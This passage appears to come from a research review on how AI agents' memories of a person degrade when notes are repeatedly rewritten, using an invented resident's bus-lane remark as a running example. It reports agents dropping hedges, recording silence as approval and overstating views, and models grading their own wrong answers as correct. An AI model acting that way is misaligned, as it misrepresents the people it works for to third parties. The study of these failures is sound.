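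The correction rate depends heavily on whether the memory system receives the correction. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) used conversations about an invented employee who had administrator access and later lost it. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned the conversations into notes, which an agent used to decide on access requests. When the conversations mentioned the change, both products updated their notes and the agent wrongly approved none of 16 requests. When the conversations didn't mention it, the notes still stated her access as fact, and the agent wrongly approved 11 requests with mem0's notes and 12 with LangMem's. Nadia's representative often doesn't receive corrections either, because she may never hear what it told the treasurer.

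An error can survive a rewrite even when the agent has just seen evidence against it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated science laboratory that rewrote its memory after every action. The memory wrongly placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The rewrite corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, which persisted through further observations of the empty pot before becoming vague and then disappearing. The location later became wrong again. This was a single run by a small model, chosen after the fact, so it shows only that such failures can happen.

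A correction may also come too late to be useful. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) argues that if a note keeps a wrong conclusion but drops the material behind it, the agent cannot recompute the answer. Suppose Nadia gave a model several figures, and it worked out that she can afford £3,000 a year in service charges. If her notes keep only that total and she later says one of the figures was wrong, the model cannot redo the sum without the others.

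People also repair errors without meaning to, by repeating themselves, which is probably the best reason to expect less damage than the simple formula implies. When Nadia raises a subject every week, the system rewrites its entry many times, but it also has many chances to receive her view again. However, she has to repeat the qualifier too, and after explaining it once, she may reasonably just say "the bus lane thing". The greatest risk is to a remark she makes only once, in an entry that the system keeps rewriting because she often talks about something related.

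### A steady push outgrows random error

Suppose Nadia's support for the bus lane, as recorded in an agent's notes, is scored on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. If each rewrite adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors partly cancel because some raise the score and others lower it. After n rewrites, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √n, or about 0.7 after 50 rewrites.

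Now suppose each rewrite instead raises her recorded support by 0.05, half the typical random error. After n rewrites the shift is 0.05 × n, which equals the random spread after 4 rewrites and reaches 2.5 points after 50. Someone who started at 4.5, barely in favour, would then be recorded at 7.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which each rewrite exaggerates the person's preference further. "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings.

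The same model tends to make the same kind of error each time it rewrites a summary, so errors in successive rewrites are correlated. This can slow the loss of qualifiers, because the model keeps the ones it tends to keep, but it also makes errors in how strongly something is stated less likely to cancel out.

Merging many remarks can reduce noise. If Nadia has made 20 comments about buses, some grumpier than she really felt, a summary of all of them may represent her better than any one comment would. With independent errors of one point each, their average would be off by only about 0.2 points. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the model introduces every time it writes.

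The difference is even greater for a council that consults the representatives of 1,000 residents. If their random errors are independent, averaging shrinks a spread of 0.7 points to about 0.02. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias of 2.5 points, so the council's result would be precise but wrong by about that amount.

### The agent may count its own notes as evidence

Suppose Nadia's September remark should double the odds that she would support a bus lane, from 1:1 to 2:1, which makes her support about 67% likely. A model then writes a summary of the remark, a reflection based on the summary and a draft letter to the council. In a later rewrite, the model treats each of these as a separate reason to believe she supports the lane.

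If a piece of evidence should multiply the odds by L, counting it k times multiplies them by Lᵏ. Nadia spoke only once, but her representative counted what she said five times, doubling the odds each time. This took them from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of 97%.

A language model doesn't usually calculate odds when it rewrites a profile, so the formula describes the effect rather than the mechanism. The mechanism could be as simple as giving the model old notes and new conversations together and instructing it to write the best-supported account of the person. Five matching entries then look like strong support unless they are marked as copies.

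A researcher could test for this by giving two agents the same evidence and letting only one also read a note derived from it. The note adds no information, so it should not change the agent's decision. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) uses nearly this design for lessons about tasks. A model writes a lesson from a run whose outcome the researchers assigned at random. Later sessions of the same model have the same evidence and differ only in the memory item they read.

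*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models trust their own stored work too much. Models answered questions, graded their answers without seeing the correct ones, and stored both the answers and the grades. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its wrong answers as correct, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. These questions had known answers, and it is still unclear how often a model makes the same mistake with notes about someone's opinions.

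### The stored view shapes the next conversation

A note also affects what the representative asks next, and so what evidence it collects. If Nadia's profile says she supports the bus lane, her representative has little reason to ask whether she does, and may instead ask when the lane should open. If she replies "After Christmas, I suppose", a model that summarises the exchange could easily record this as further support, even though she was only asked about timing.

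*Belief Memory* (2026) describes this loop for agents that use software tools. Once an agent has stored the conclusion that a tool failed, it becomes less likely to try the tool again, so it misses the observation that would prove the conclusion wrong.

The note can also affect how the representative reads a reply. In one case from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents defer too much to remembered preferences, an agent had to recommend one of two models, Atlas or Boreal, for work with financial documents. It acknowledged that Boreal had the better figures but chose Atlas, in line with its memory of the user. In other cases, an outdated memory affects the answer even though the agent recognises the newer one. Similarly, a representative whose notes describe Nadia as a firm supporter might take "I'm not sure about the bus lane any more" for a passing mood.

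Silence is hard to interpret. Suppose the representative sends Nadia a draft response to the council. If she agrees with it, she leaves it unanswered 95% of the time. If she disagrees, she still leaves it unanswered 80% of the time, mostly because she hasn't opened it. Her silence therefore multiplies the odds that she agrees by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. An agent that records the draft as approved treats this very weak evidence as consent. Five unanswered drafts provide less than five times as much evidence as one, because a neglected inbox would explain them all. If the representative never showed her the draft, her silence is no evidence of whether she agrees.

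This loop can slow when a leading question annoys someone into correcting it. A badly wrong note is more likely than a slightly wrong one to provoke a reply such as "Who told you I was in favour?", so in direct conversation large errors may be corrected while smaller ones go unnoticed. This check works less well when the representative mostly deals with third parties.

### Five rewrites of the bus-lane remark

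In this invented sequence, every step is a small one.

| Rewrite | What happened | Note afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First note | Nadia makes her September remark. | Nadia would probably back a one-year trial of the bus lane if shops can still get deliveries. |
| 1 | She asks for bus times to the station. | Nadia takes the bus. She would back a one-year trial of the bus lane if shops can still get deliveries. |
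| 2 | She complains about a delivery van parked on the pavement. | Nadia takes the bus and would back a one-year trial of the bus lane. Delivery vans annoy her. |
| 3 | Her representative asks when the lane should open, and she replies, "After Christmas, I suppose." | Nadia supports the bus lane and wants it to open after Christmas. |
| 4 | Her representative sends her a draft response to the council. She doesn't reply. | Nadia supports the bus lane and has approved a response to the council. |
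| 5 | Overnight, the system merges the note with the draft and with a reflection that she prefers buses to cars. | Nadia is a firm supporter of the bus lane and has confirmed this several times. |

The first rewrite drops "probably" to make room for something unrelated. The second drops the condition about deliveries, perhaps because it seems at odds with Nadia's complaint about the van. By the third, the one-year limit is gone and a leading question has produced what looks like new support. The fourth records her silence as approval. Nadia says nothing between the fourth and fifth rewrites, yet the fifth makes the strongest claim of the six notes.

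The September remark and "After Christmas, I suppose" are still all she has said about the bus lane. A reviewer who compared each note only with the previous one might approve all five edits, but would reject the last note at once if they compared it with her own words.

### When errors should not compound

If a system adds notes but never edits them, its old notes cannot degrade. Early mistakes can persist for years, but rewriting does not make them larger. This persistence is the main drawback of *ConCise*, which adds notes without editing them. In one of its test questions, a model had to work out which of two films had the director who died earlier. The model stored an uncertain early conclusion, and later evidence did not overturn it. The same model answered correctly when it kept the full text.

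Rebuilding a summary from the raw record prevents errors in the old summary from carrying over into the new one. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) separates three sources of damage: a model loses information when it first condenses a batch of experience, earlier flawed notes influence how it handles the next batch, and editing gradually erodes entries. Rebuilding leaves only the first, if the system keeps its old notes out of the input.

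A middle course is to keep rewriting the notes but check them against the raw log at intervals. Lam and colleagues give a bound on the error. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, T rewrites can add up to T · ε. Checking every N rewrites limits the total to about N · ε, plus whatever the check fails to repair. With ε = 0.05 on Nadia's seven-point scale, 50 unchecked rewrites could shift her recorded view by up to 2.5 points. A check after every tenth rewrite would limit the shift to about 0.5 if the checks work well, but Lam and colleagues offer no experiment to show that they do.

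Errors can also fade without a formal check if each rewrite gives enough weight to what the person has just said. Let e(t) be the error in Nadia's position after t rewrites, c the share of the old error that survives each one, and b the new push:

e(t) = c · e(t−1) + b

If c is below 1, the error levels off at b/(1 − c). With b = 0.05 and c = 0.8, it settles at 0.25 points, whereas with c = 1 it grows without limit. Choi and colleagues discuss the same principle, which mathematicians call contraction, and warn that a memory could also achieve it by ignoring history altogether. Nadia's representative would then lose her old opinions along with its old errors. Contraction also requires Nadia to keep talking about the subject, because a conversation about her boiler doesn't correct the bus-lane note.

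When Nadia rarely mentions a subject, leaving its entry alone may be safer. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, argues for dividing memory into modules, so that an update changes the agent's behaviour only on requests that use the updated modules. If the bus lane has its own entry, and the model may edit that entry only after a conversation about the bus lane, fifty conversations about other things will leave Nadia's condition unchanged.

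## Which way repeated rewriting pushes a person's views

Over many rewrites, a steady push in one direction changes a note more than random errors do, but a single rewritten note can't show which of the two caused a change. To find out, a researcher has to rewrite the same note many times in separate runs. If the results scatter evenly around the original, the errors are random, but if their average has shifted, the rewriting is pushing the note in one direction.

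Runs that start from different notes then show which way rewriting shifts the recorded views. A model that makes everyone sound slightly keener would shift the notes on a reluctant supporter and a lifelong campaigner in the same direction, whereas one that tends to write about mild support would make the two sets of notes more alike.

### Telephone chains and attractors

In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and the last one says aloud what they heard. Researchers can run a similar chain with language models, giving each model call only an instruction and the previous call's output. Psychologists have run such chains with people since the 1930s.

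In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains starting from 20 human-written texts. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

They were looking for attractors. An attractor is a state that chains approach from different starting points. To find one, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores at the two ends of the chains:

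final score = I + s × initial score

The attractor's position is I/(1 − s), the score that rewriting would leave unchanged. Its strength is 1 − s, which is 1 when every chain ends at the same score (s = 0) and 0 when the texts end as far apart as they began (s = 1).

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this measure. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and soon fell to almost nothing. The attractor's position often depended on the model. For instance, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. Attractors were strongest when models were told to continue the text and weakest when they were told to rephrase it.

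The result after one step often predicted later results poorly. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. A developer who tests a memory system on only one rewrite could therefore choose the wrong model.

### What survives a hundred relays

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) extended the method to facts, certainty, arguments and emotions. For each condition, they ran 100 chains of 100 steps, using only one model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, they told the model to share "the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". At the end, the model rewrote the result for a human reader.

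The first text was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, in which the researchers had marked 26 details. On average, 8.8 survived. Most losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the chains settled at about nine details. Rewriting the result for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details.

The city's name survived in every chain, and people's names lasted longer than the words that qualified or supported a claim. Half of the hedges disappeared within one step, and half of the quotations and percentages within three. At a loss rate of 5% per step, it would take about 14 steps to lose half. Attributions also faded. The story named a councilman who voted against the plan, but only 1% of the people who read the relayed version could identify him.

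Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that tentative claims can reach the end of a chain without their hedges. The library story is weak evidence for this, because the claims they tracked disappeared about as fast as the hedges, and a misreading results only when a claim survives without its hedge.

These chains mostly deleted things, and the story shrank to about 50 words. Other tasks can replace true details with false ones. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. When the other language was Thai, the fine had gone to a bus by the tenth round, and by the hundredth a small car had received compensation after a rock hit it. French did much less damage. These changes look more like random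 errors that no later step could repair than a pull towards any particular story.

### Certainty, arguments and emotion

The clearest attractor in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments was in how certain a text sounded. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, describing the link as anything from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, their averages were within 0.6 points of each other, at around 4.4. The hedged texts had gained up to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones had lost up to 2.6. By Perez and colleagues' measure, the attractor's strength would be roughly 0.9.

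All ten versions were about sweeteners, though, and the model's training data probably included a lot of writing about them. The figure of 4.4 may partly reflect how confidently people usually write about sweeteners. A model's training provides no similar information about how sure Nadia is about a bus lane.

The researchers tested arguments using texts about two disputes, one over allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and one over a controversial speaker at a university. Each text gave two arguments for each side, one of a kind that people tend to find persuasive and one weaker. The chains kept 25% of the key phrases from the strong arguments and 14% from the weak ones. Arguments for and against survived about equally well.

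Strength mattered much less when an argument was rewritten on its own. The environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its key phrases on its own, but only 14% when it was rewritten with the other three arguments. Suppose Nadia says she would back the bus lane because it would ease congestion, and because her father's bus keeps making him late for the clinic. If the same thing happens in an agent's notes about her, they are likely to keep the point about congestion and lose the one about her father, even if he is her main reason.

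Another text set out three views about how organisations should handle personal data. By the end of the rewriting, an average of 0.91 views out of the three were still recognisable from their keywords. The model also tended to turn people's views into an impersonal framework of factors to consider. This is a particular problem for a representative, whose job is to report what one person thinks.

The texts about emotion were social media posts by someone leaving a job. The most excited posts lost more than 3 points on a seven-point intensity scale, while a moderately excited one lost less than 1. In another test, each post expressed a different emotion, and a model judged which emotion was dominant at each stage.

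| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 steps | Still dominant after rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Disgust usually turned into hope. Anxiety stayed almost unchanged through the chain of rewrites, but more than half of the anxious posts became hopeful in the last step, when the model rewrote them for a human reader. A representative does that kind of rewriting whenever it writes to someone, so it could have an accurate note that Nadia is worried about the roof and still send the treasurer a cheerful message.

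The researchers also showed people original or relayed texts, with about 200 participants for each type of content. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Readers found the relayed versions of the sweetener texts more credible. The hedged text's credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 out of 7, and readers also thought the relayed version's level of confidence was more appropriate.

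These results come from different texts, so they don't show that people trusted the same text more while learning less from it. Readers also noticed some of the damage, rating the relayed library story as less informative, the relayed campus debate as much less balanced, and the relayed posts as less genuine. However, the treasurer may not notice a missing "probably", because a short, confident sentence about Nadia's views doesn't look incomplete.

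### Moderate chains and hardened notes

These chains made confident texts less confident, but notes about people often become firmer. In Liu and Zhao's audit, for example, a man was learning about modifications to his car, but according to the note he had already made them.

Part of the conflict disappears when the person starts out unsure. A text that scores 2.4 for assertiveness has to become more certain to reach 4.4. The same pull toward the middle that moderates a zealot's view could therefore make "I'd probably back the bus lane" more certain. But it can't explain a note that calls Nadia a firm supporter, because that goes past the middle.

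The studies also measure different things. The sentence "Nadia has backed a one-year trial" is calm and might score near the middle for assertiveness, but it is false if she only said she might back one.

The instruction given to the model may explain some of the rest. A model told to share the important parts of a text can leave out a weak preference. An instruction to record the user's preferences implies that there are some to record, and a profile with a heading for transport encourages the model to add an entry such as "supports the bus lane". Neither Perez and colleagues nor Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this hypothesis.

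The closest evidence is that instructions affect how strongly chains of rewrites converge. Perez and colleagues confirmed in a separate experiment that chains converge more strongly when the instructions leave more room for variation. Mohamed and colleagues report that more restrictive prompts reduce distortion. But neither study measured how certain the texts sounded.

Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They could take tentative and firm remarks by real people and run them through two sets of chains with the same model, changing only the instruction. If the hypothesis is right, firm remarks should soften when the model is told to share the important parts, but stay firm or harden when it is told to record preferences. If they soften in both, the hardening in agents' notes probably comes from something else, such as leading questions or silence that the agent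 treats as consent.

### The story a model tells about a life

A model can also impose a familiar framing on a person in a single summary. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarise 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. Each interviewee spoke about 3,000 words on average. The models most often identified themes of resilience, family and personal growth.

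Three psychology researchers then read eight of the interviews in full and compared them with the summaries. They repeatedly found that the models had left out or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. Another summary mentioned the murder of someone's father as a plain fact. A woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, but her summary didn't mention it.

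Some of the distortions made people look worse. One man described doing well at school before falling into an addiction connected with his family, but in a summary his whole life had revolved around addiction. A Black interviewee who had grown up with few positive experiences of white people was summarised as having a "hatred for white people".

Some of the positive tilt may come from the prompt. Its instructions were to focus on how the person finds meaning in life and to list their core values, which makes an uplifting answer more likely. Many of the people may also have been resilient.

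To isolate what the models added, Subbiah and colleagues reran the summaries on the same interviews with a sentence stating the person's race and gender. That sentence made all three models less likely to identify personal growth or self-awareness as a theme in Black men's stories. The researchers say that many of the shifts were small, but a representative whose profile lists someone's race and gender is given that label at every rewrite.

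### Who would be misread most

If the pull is towards the typical, the people it misrepresents most are those who are far from typical. This follows from Perez and colleagues' line, which can be rearranged as:

change in score = strength × (attractor's position − initial score)

Rewriting barely changes the record of a person who already sounds like the model's usual output, however strong the pull is. In the sweetener experiment, a text that started at 4.4 would have stayed near 4.4, while the most assertive texts lost more than 2 points. Going by these experiments, the people whose views are most at risk of distortion are those who are very unsure or very sure, who feel disgust or intense excitement, who hold a common view for an uncommon reason, or whose painful experiences didn't lead to personal growth.

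An average across people can completely hide a shift toward the middle. Suppose one resident's view scores 2.4 for certainty and another's scores 6.4, and their representatives' notes put both at 4.4. The average is correct, although each note is wrong by 2 points, so a developer testing a memory system needs to check errors for unusual users separately. A council that consults the two representatives would conclude that the residents agree more than they do.

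Research on group summaries offers an analogy. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI has changed their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Models summarised the opinions, and a separate model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1. Scores for people who saw themselves as in the minority were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI.

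They often hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the study suggests this made their opinions easier to overlook. When the researchers instead used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, those opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.04. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. For randomly chosen groups, the gap was at most 0.002. The scoring model's agreement with human judges was only moderate, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

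Models can also understate disagreement. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of film reviews, where critics often contradict each other. Some models, including GPT-5, could represent the disagreement reasonably well, but others did much worse with the same method.

A model summarising a year of Nadia's remarks might make the same errors it makes with the opinions of a group. If she mentions deliveries once among 50 comments about buses, it might leave deliveries out. If she praises the bus lane on Monday and condemns it on Thursday, it might average the two views. But these studies tested summaries of many people's opinions, written in one pass. They don't show how often these errors occur in an agent's memory of one person.

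### How a memory update differs from a telephone chain

A memory update draws on the latest conversation as well as the existing memory, whereas each step in a telephone chain receives only the previous text. The new conversation can counter the pull of repeated rewriting if the person returns to the subject.

Suppose Nadia's real certainty about the bus lane is 2.4 and the model's attractor is at 4.4. Each rewrite moves the note a tenth of the way towards the attractor and a tenth of the way towards what she has just said. The note settles at 3.4, halfway between the two. If she mentions the bus lane in only one conversation in five, it settles at about 4.1 on average, close to the 4.4 it would reach if she never mentioned it again. The rates are invented, but the example shows that new evidence has to arrive often to offset even a modest pull.

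New conversations can also add errors that a telephone chain can't produce, such as the apparent support in Nadia's answer to a leading question.

Space matters too, because the model in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains could shorten a text without limit, whereas a profile may have room to keep a condition word for word. Many systems also rewrite an entry only when a related conversation occurs, so 100 steps in a chain could correspond to years of use. But the library story lost half of its hedges in the first step. A chain most closely resembles a real memory in the first few rewrites of something Nadia says only once.

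## Experiments on agents that keep rewriting their own memory

Six studies have followed agents that keep updating their memories with new material, for from four rounds to 400 steps. Most of the memories got worse, though a few held up well. Two studies tested memories of lessons about how to do a task, and the other four tested memories of facts about invented people and their projects.

### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

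A memory can be bad because the agent had poor experience to learn from, so a test of rewriting has to start with good material. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* does this with puzzles that imitate ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Each puzzle's rule specifies which objects to select and what to do with them. For example, the program might have to recolour the largest object or draw a border around every object inside a frame.

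The researchers took 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the puzzles and their correct solutions, then use the lessons to solve the same puzzles again. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 puzzles in one pass, it solved every puzzle, even after refreshing the lessons 50 times. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round, or about 10 of the 19. Both versions used the same puzzles and solutions, so the difference comes from how the model updated its lessons.

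The paper's abstract reports this as a failure on 54% of the puzzles, but the body gives 54% as the accuracy and 46% as the failure rate. The body's figures fit the plotted accuracy of 52.6% much better.

A fall from 100% probably overstates the damage. If the original 19 puzzles were chosen because GPT-5.4 had solved each of them in one particular run, it would have failed some of them on a second run anyway. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which the model solved at least once in ten tries without memory. On a single try, it solved an average of 58.5% of them without memory, 55.1% with the lessons it had revised over one pass through the puzzles, and 38.5% with the lessons it had revised over ten. The 20-point fall from the score without memory is a safer estimate of the damage, and it is much larger than the variation between runs,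 which was about 5 points. After the tenth pass, GPT-5.4 failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten tries.

### Memories that help before they hurt

Four newer models showed a rise and then a fall. Each used a coding agent that let it freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
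| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

At the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it, whereas GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with theirs. The small differences mean little. If this test used 50 puzzles, as other tests in the study did, GPT-5.5 gained one puzzle at its best and then lost six.

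Scores followed the same curve in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, too, peaking after about 20 updates and then declining up to the hundredth. They also fell in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a memory built from 8 examples gave a score of 0.64, but one built from 128 examples gave 0.20, no better than no memory. One stored routine in a WebShop memory led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results without buying anything, and deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate.

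The researchers also tested seven published memory systems, including Mem0 and LangMem, and each fell from its best score in at least one setting. That criterion is fairly easy to meet, because a system could pass most of the tests and still count as declining. Long prompts don't explain the drops in puzzle accuracy, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

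### Which part of the update does the damage

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed what it could see or do at each update. They did this to separate the damage caused by initially condensing the material, by having old notes in view, and by editing those notes.

| What GPT-5.4 could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its existing lessons | 43.2% |
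| Add lessons, with the old ones in view, but never edit or delete | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original examples and write no lessons | 76.6% |

These figures don't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Forbidding edits and deletions gained about 7 points, and hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. Letting the model delete lessons also helped a lot, which suggests that it could often recognise a bad lesson even when it couldn't improve one.

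If notes about people behave similarly, a system that never edits its old entries could still go wrong, because those entries would affect how it reads each new remark.

The study also describes faults in the lessons themselves. When GPT-5.4 had to write a lesson after every eight examples, it often merged puzzles of different types into a single lesson. When it could choose what to keep, it eventually held examples of all six types, but only after 71 steps and 568 examples. Another fault comes from too little variety in the examples. After many puzzles of one type, the model could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

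An agent's memory can keep a lesson but lose the conditions under which it applies, and this is the fault most like misreading a person. In a simulated household, such lessons led an agent to confuse two similar tasks, only one of which required it to clean an object before putting it away. Across a series of 15 laboratory tasks, a memory that carried over everything from earlier tasks picked up overgeneral lessons about five times as fast as a memory built separately for each task.

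### What happened when the agent kept its examples

The researchers then compared three rules for what the agent could store. The first required it to turn every batch of examples into lessons and discard the examples. The second let it choose between keeping examples and writing lessons. The third let it keep or delete examples but not write lessons.

Agents that could choose between storing examples and writing lessons filled their stores with examples, up to the limit of 50 or 100, and wrote few lessons. They were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons. Agents that couldn't write lessons did at least as well as those that could choose. When the researchers removed the stored examples and left only the lessons, accuracy fell to what it was without any memory.

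Full logs also did well against published methods for writing lessons. In the simulated household, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with logs of all its past runs, and 58% to 85% with lessons, depending on the method. But lessons sometimes worked better. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with the best lessons and 70% with the best selection of logs. The paper's tables label these logs as summarised, so this comparison is partly between text summarised once and text summarised many times.

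These experiments all concern lessons about tasks. A puzzle has a right answer, and a worked solution can be directly useful for the next puzzle, whereas Nadia's remark about a service charge in March isn't a solution she can reuse in June. Lessons in the experiments are also scored by whether they help the agent, so a false lesson that helps would count as a good one. The experiments are strong evidence that the update process can spoil a memory made from good material, but much weaker evidence about how quickly this would happen to a record of someone's views.

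### A memory that collapsed in one step

An agent can also lose most of its notes in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent working in AppWorld with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model rewrites its accumulated notes in full at every step. At step 60, the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

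This is one event in one case study, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it happens. They were also introducing a rival system, ACE, which adds and updates separate entries instead of rewriting everything. ACE seems to avoid this collapse, but it was one of the seven systems that *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found to decline in at least one setting.

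Developers can easily catch a collapse of this size, for example by rejecting any rewrite that removes more than half of the notes, but that check would miss a rewrite that removed only the word "probably".

### Losing facts over 50 sessions

Most personal memories should change more slowly than this, over months of separate conversations. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) simulated this slower change in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. A program inserted facts such as a budget or a diet into generated conversations, then changed some of them and added similar facts about other people. Because the right answer was known at every point, the researchers could score replies by rule, without a model as judge.

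In the main 50-session runs, the researchers tested ten memory systems at intervals from the eighth session onwards. Two store the original passages and search them when a question arrives, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Three others put the whole memory into the prompt and have a model keep it up to date. The table shows the share of planted facts that had disappeared from memory by session 50, for the simplest RAG system and the three that rewrite their memory.

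| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages with search | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Running summary | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Consolidated memory | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |

The 1% in the last column is the best evidence in these six studies that a model can keep rewriting a memory without ruining it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also rarely gave out-of-date answers from the notes it managed itself. But it lost far more than the older Haiku 4.5 when it kept a running summary or a consolidated memory. Zhu and colleagues found that memories with a tight length limit lost facts under every model, so Haiku 5.5 may have done well with its own notes partly because it had room to write.

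Changing the model that maintains the memory can also cause losses. In some runs, the researchers did this at session 30. When Haiku 4.5 had been maintaining a consolidated memory, the share of stored facts that were lost rose by 64 percentage points because of the swap. The puzzle researchers saw something similar when GPT-5.4 wrote a good set of lessons and the much smaller GPT-5-nano took over the updates. Companies regularly replace the models behind their assistants, and a user would have little reason to connect a new release with the assistant forgetting something they said last year.

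Keeping the original passages also led to errors. As similar facts accumulated, the simple RAG system's accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 29 to 37 points, even though those facts were still in the store. When a fact had changed, the system gave an old version 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 4% to 25% for the consolidated memory. A representative with a record of everything Nadia has said could therefore find her September remark about the bus lane but miss her November remark opposing it.

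These tests check whether a memory contains exact values, such as the amount of a budget. They don't measure whether it preserves hedges or overstates preferences.

### Fifteen months of invented users

In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to the kind of profile a representative needs. They generated 15 months of activity for ten synthetic users, averaging 1,772 recorded actions each across 16 apps. The users rarely state their preferences, so a memory system has to infer most of them from searches, purchases and messages. The preferences also change with the seasons and with events such as a new job.

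The researchers tested five memory systems every three months on two kinds of task, using the same memory for both. In one, the system had to reconstruct part of the user's current profile, such as their workout routine. In the other, it had to use the profile in a service, for instance by choosing suitable search filters. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, between the first test and the last.

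| System | How it stores new material | Whole profile | Preferences only | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Keeps the original passages | −4.4 | −11.3 | +2.8 |
| HippoRAG2 | Adds extracted facts beside the old ones | −6.6 | −15.9 | +4.0 |
| A-Mem | Revises linked notes | −8.9 | −26.5 | +4.9 |
| MemoryOS | Summarises in layers | −14.2 | −25.2 | +1.2 |
| SimpleMem | Merges related memories | −16.7 | −23.6 | −1.5 |

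RAG's profiles also got worse, even though it doesn't rewrite anything, so part of the decline comes from searching a larger and more crowded record. Profiles from the three systems that merge or revise their notes declined more. Rewriting may explain the difference, but these systems also differ from RAG in several other ways, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

In one example, a single email showed that a user liked to learn at their own pace from in-depth technical white papers and webinars. SimpleMem found the email and answered correctly in the first three tests. By the fourth, a growing number of entries about workshops and cooking had pushed the email out of the evidence the system retrieved. By the fifth, the system described someone who preferred hands-on learning and didn't mention white papers or webinars. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the way SimpleMem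 merges frequent behaviour into general summaries.

Habits survived better because the users kept repeating them. RAG, HippoRAG2 and A-Mem all finished within 4 points of their starting scores on habits. A-Mem became better at recalling habits that hadn't changed, apparently because it added a linked note each time a habit recurred.

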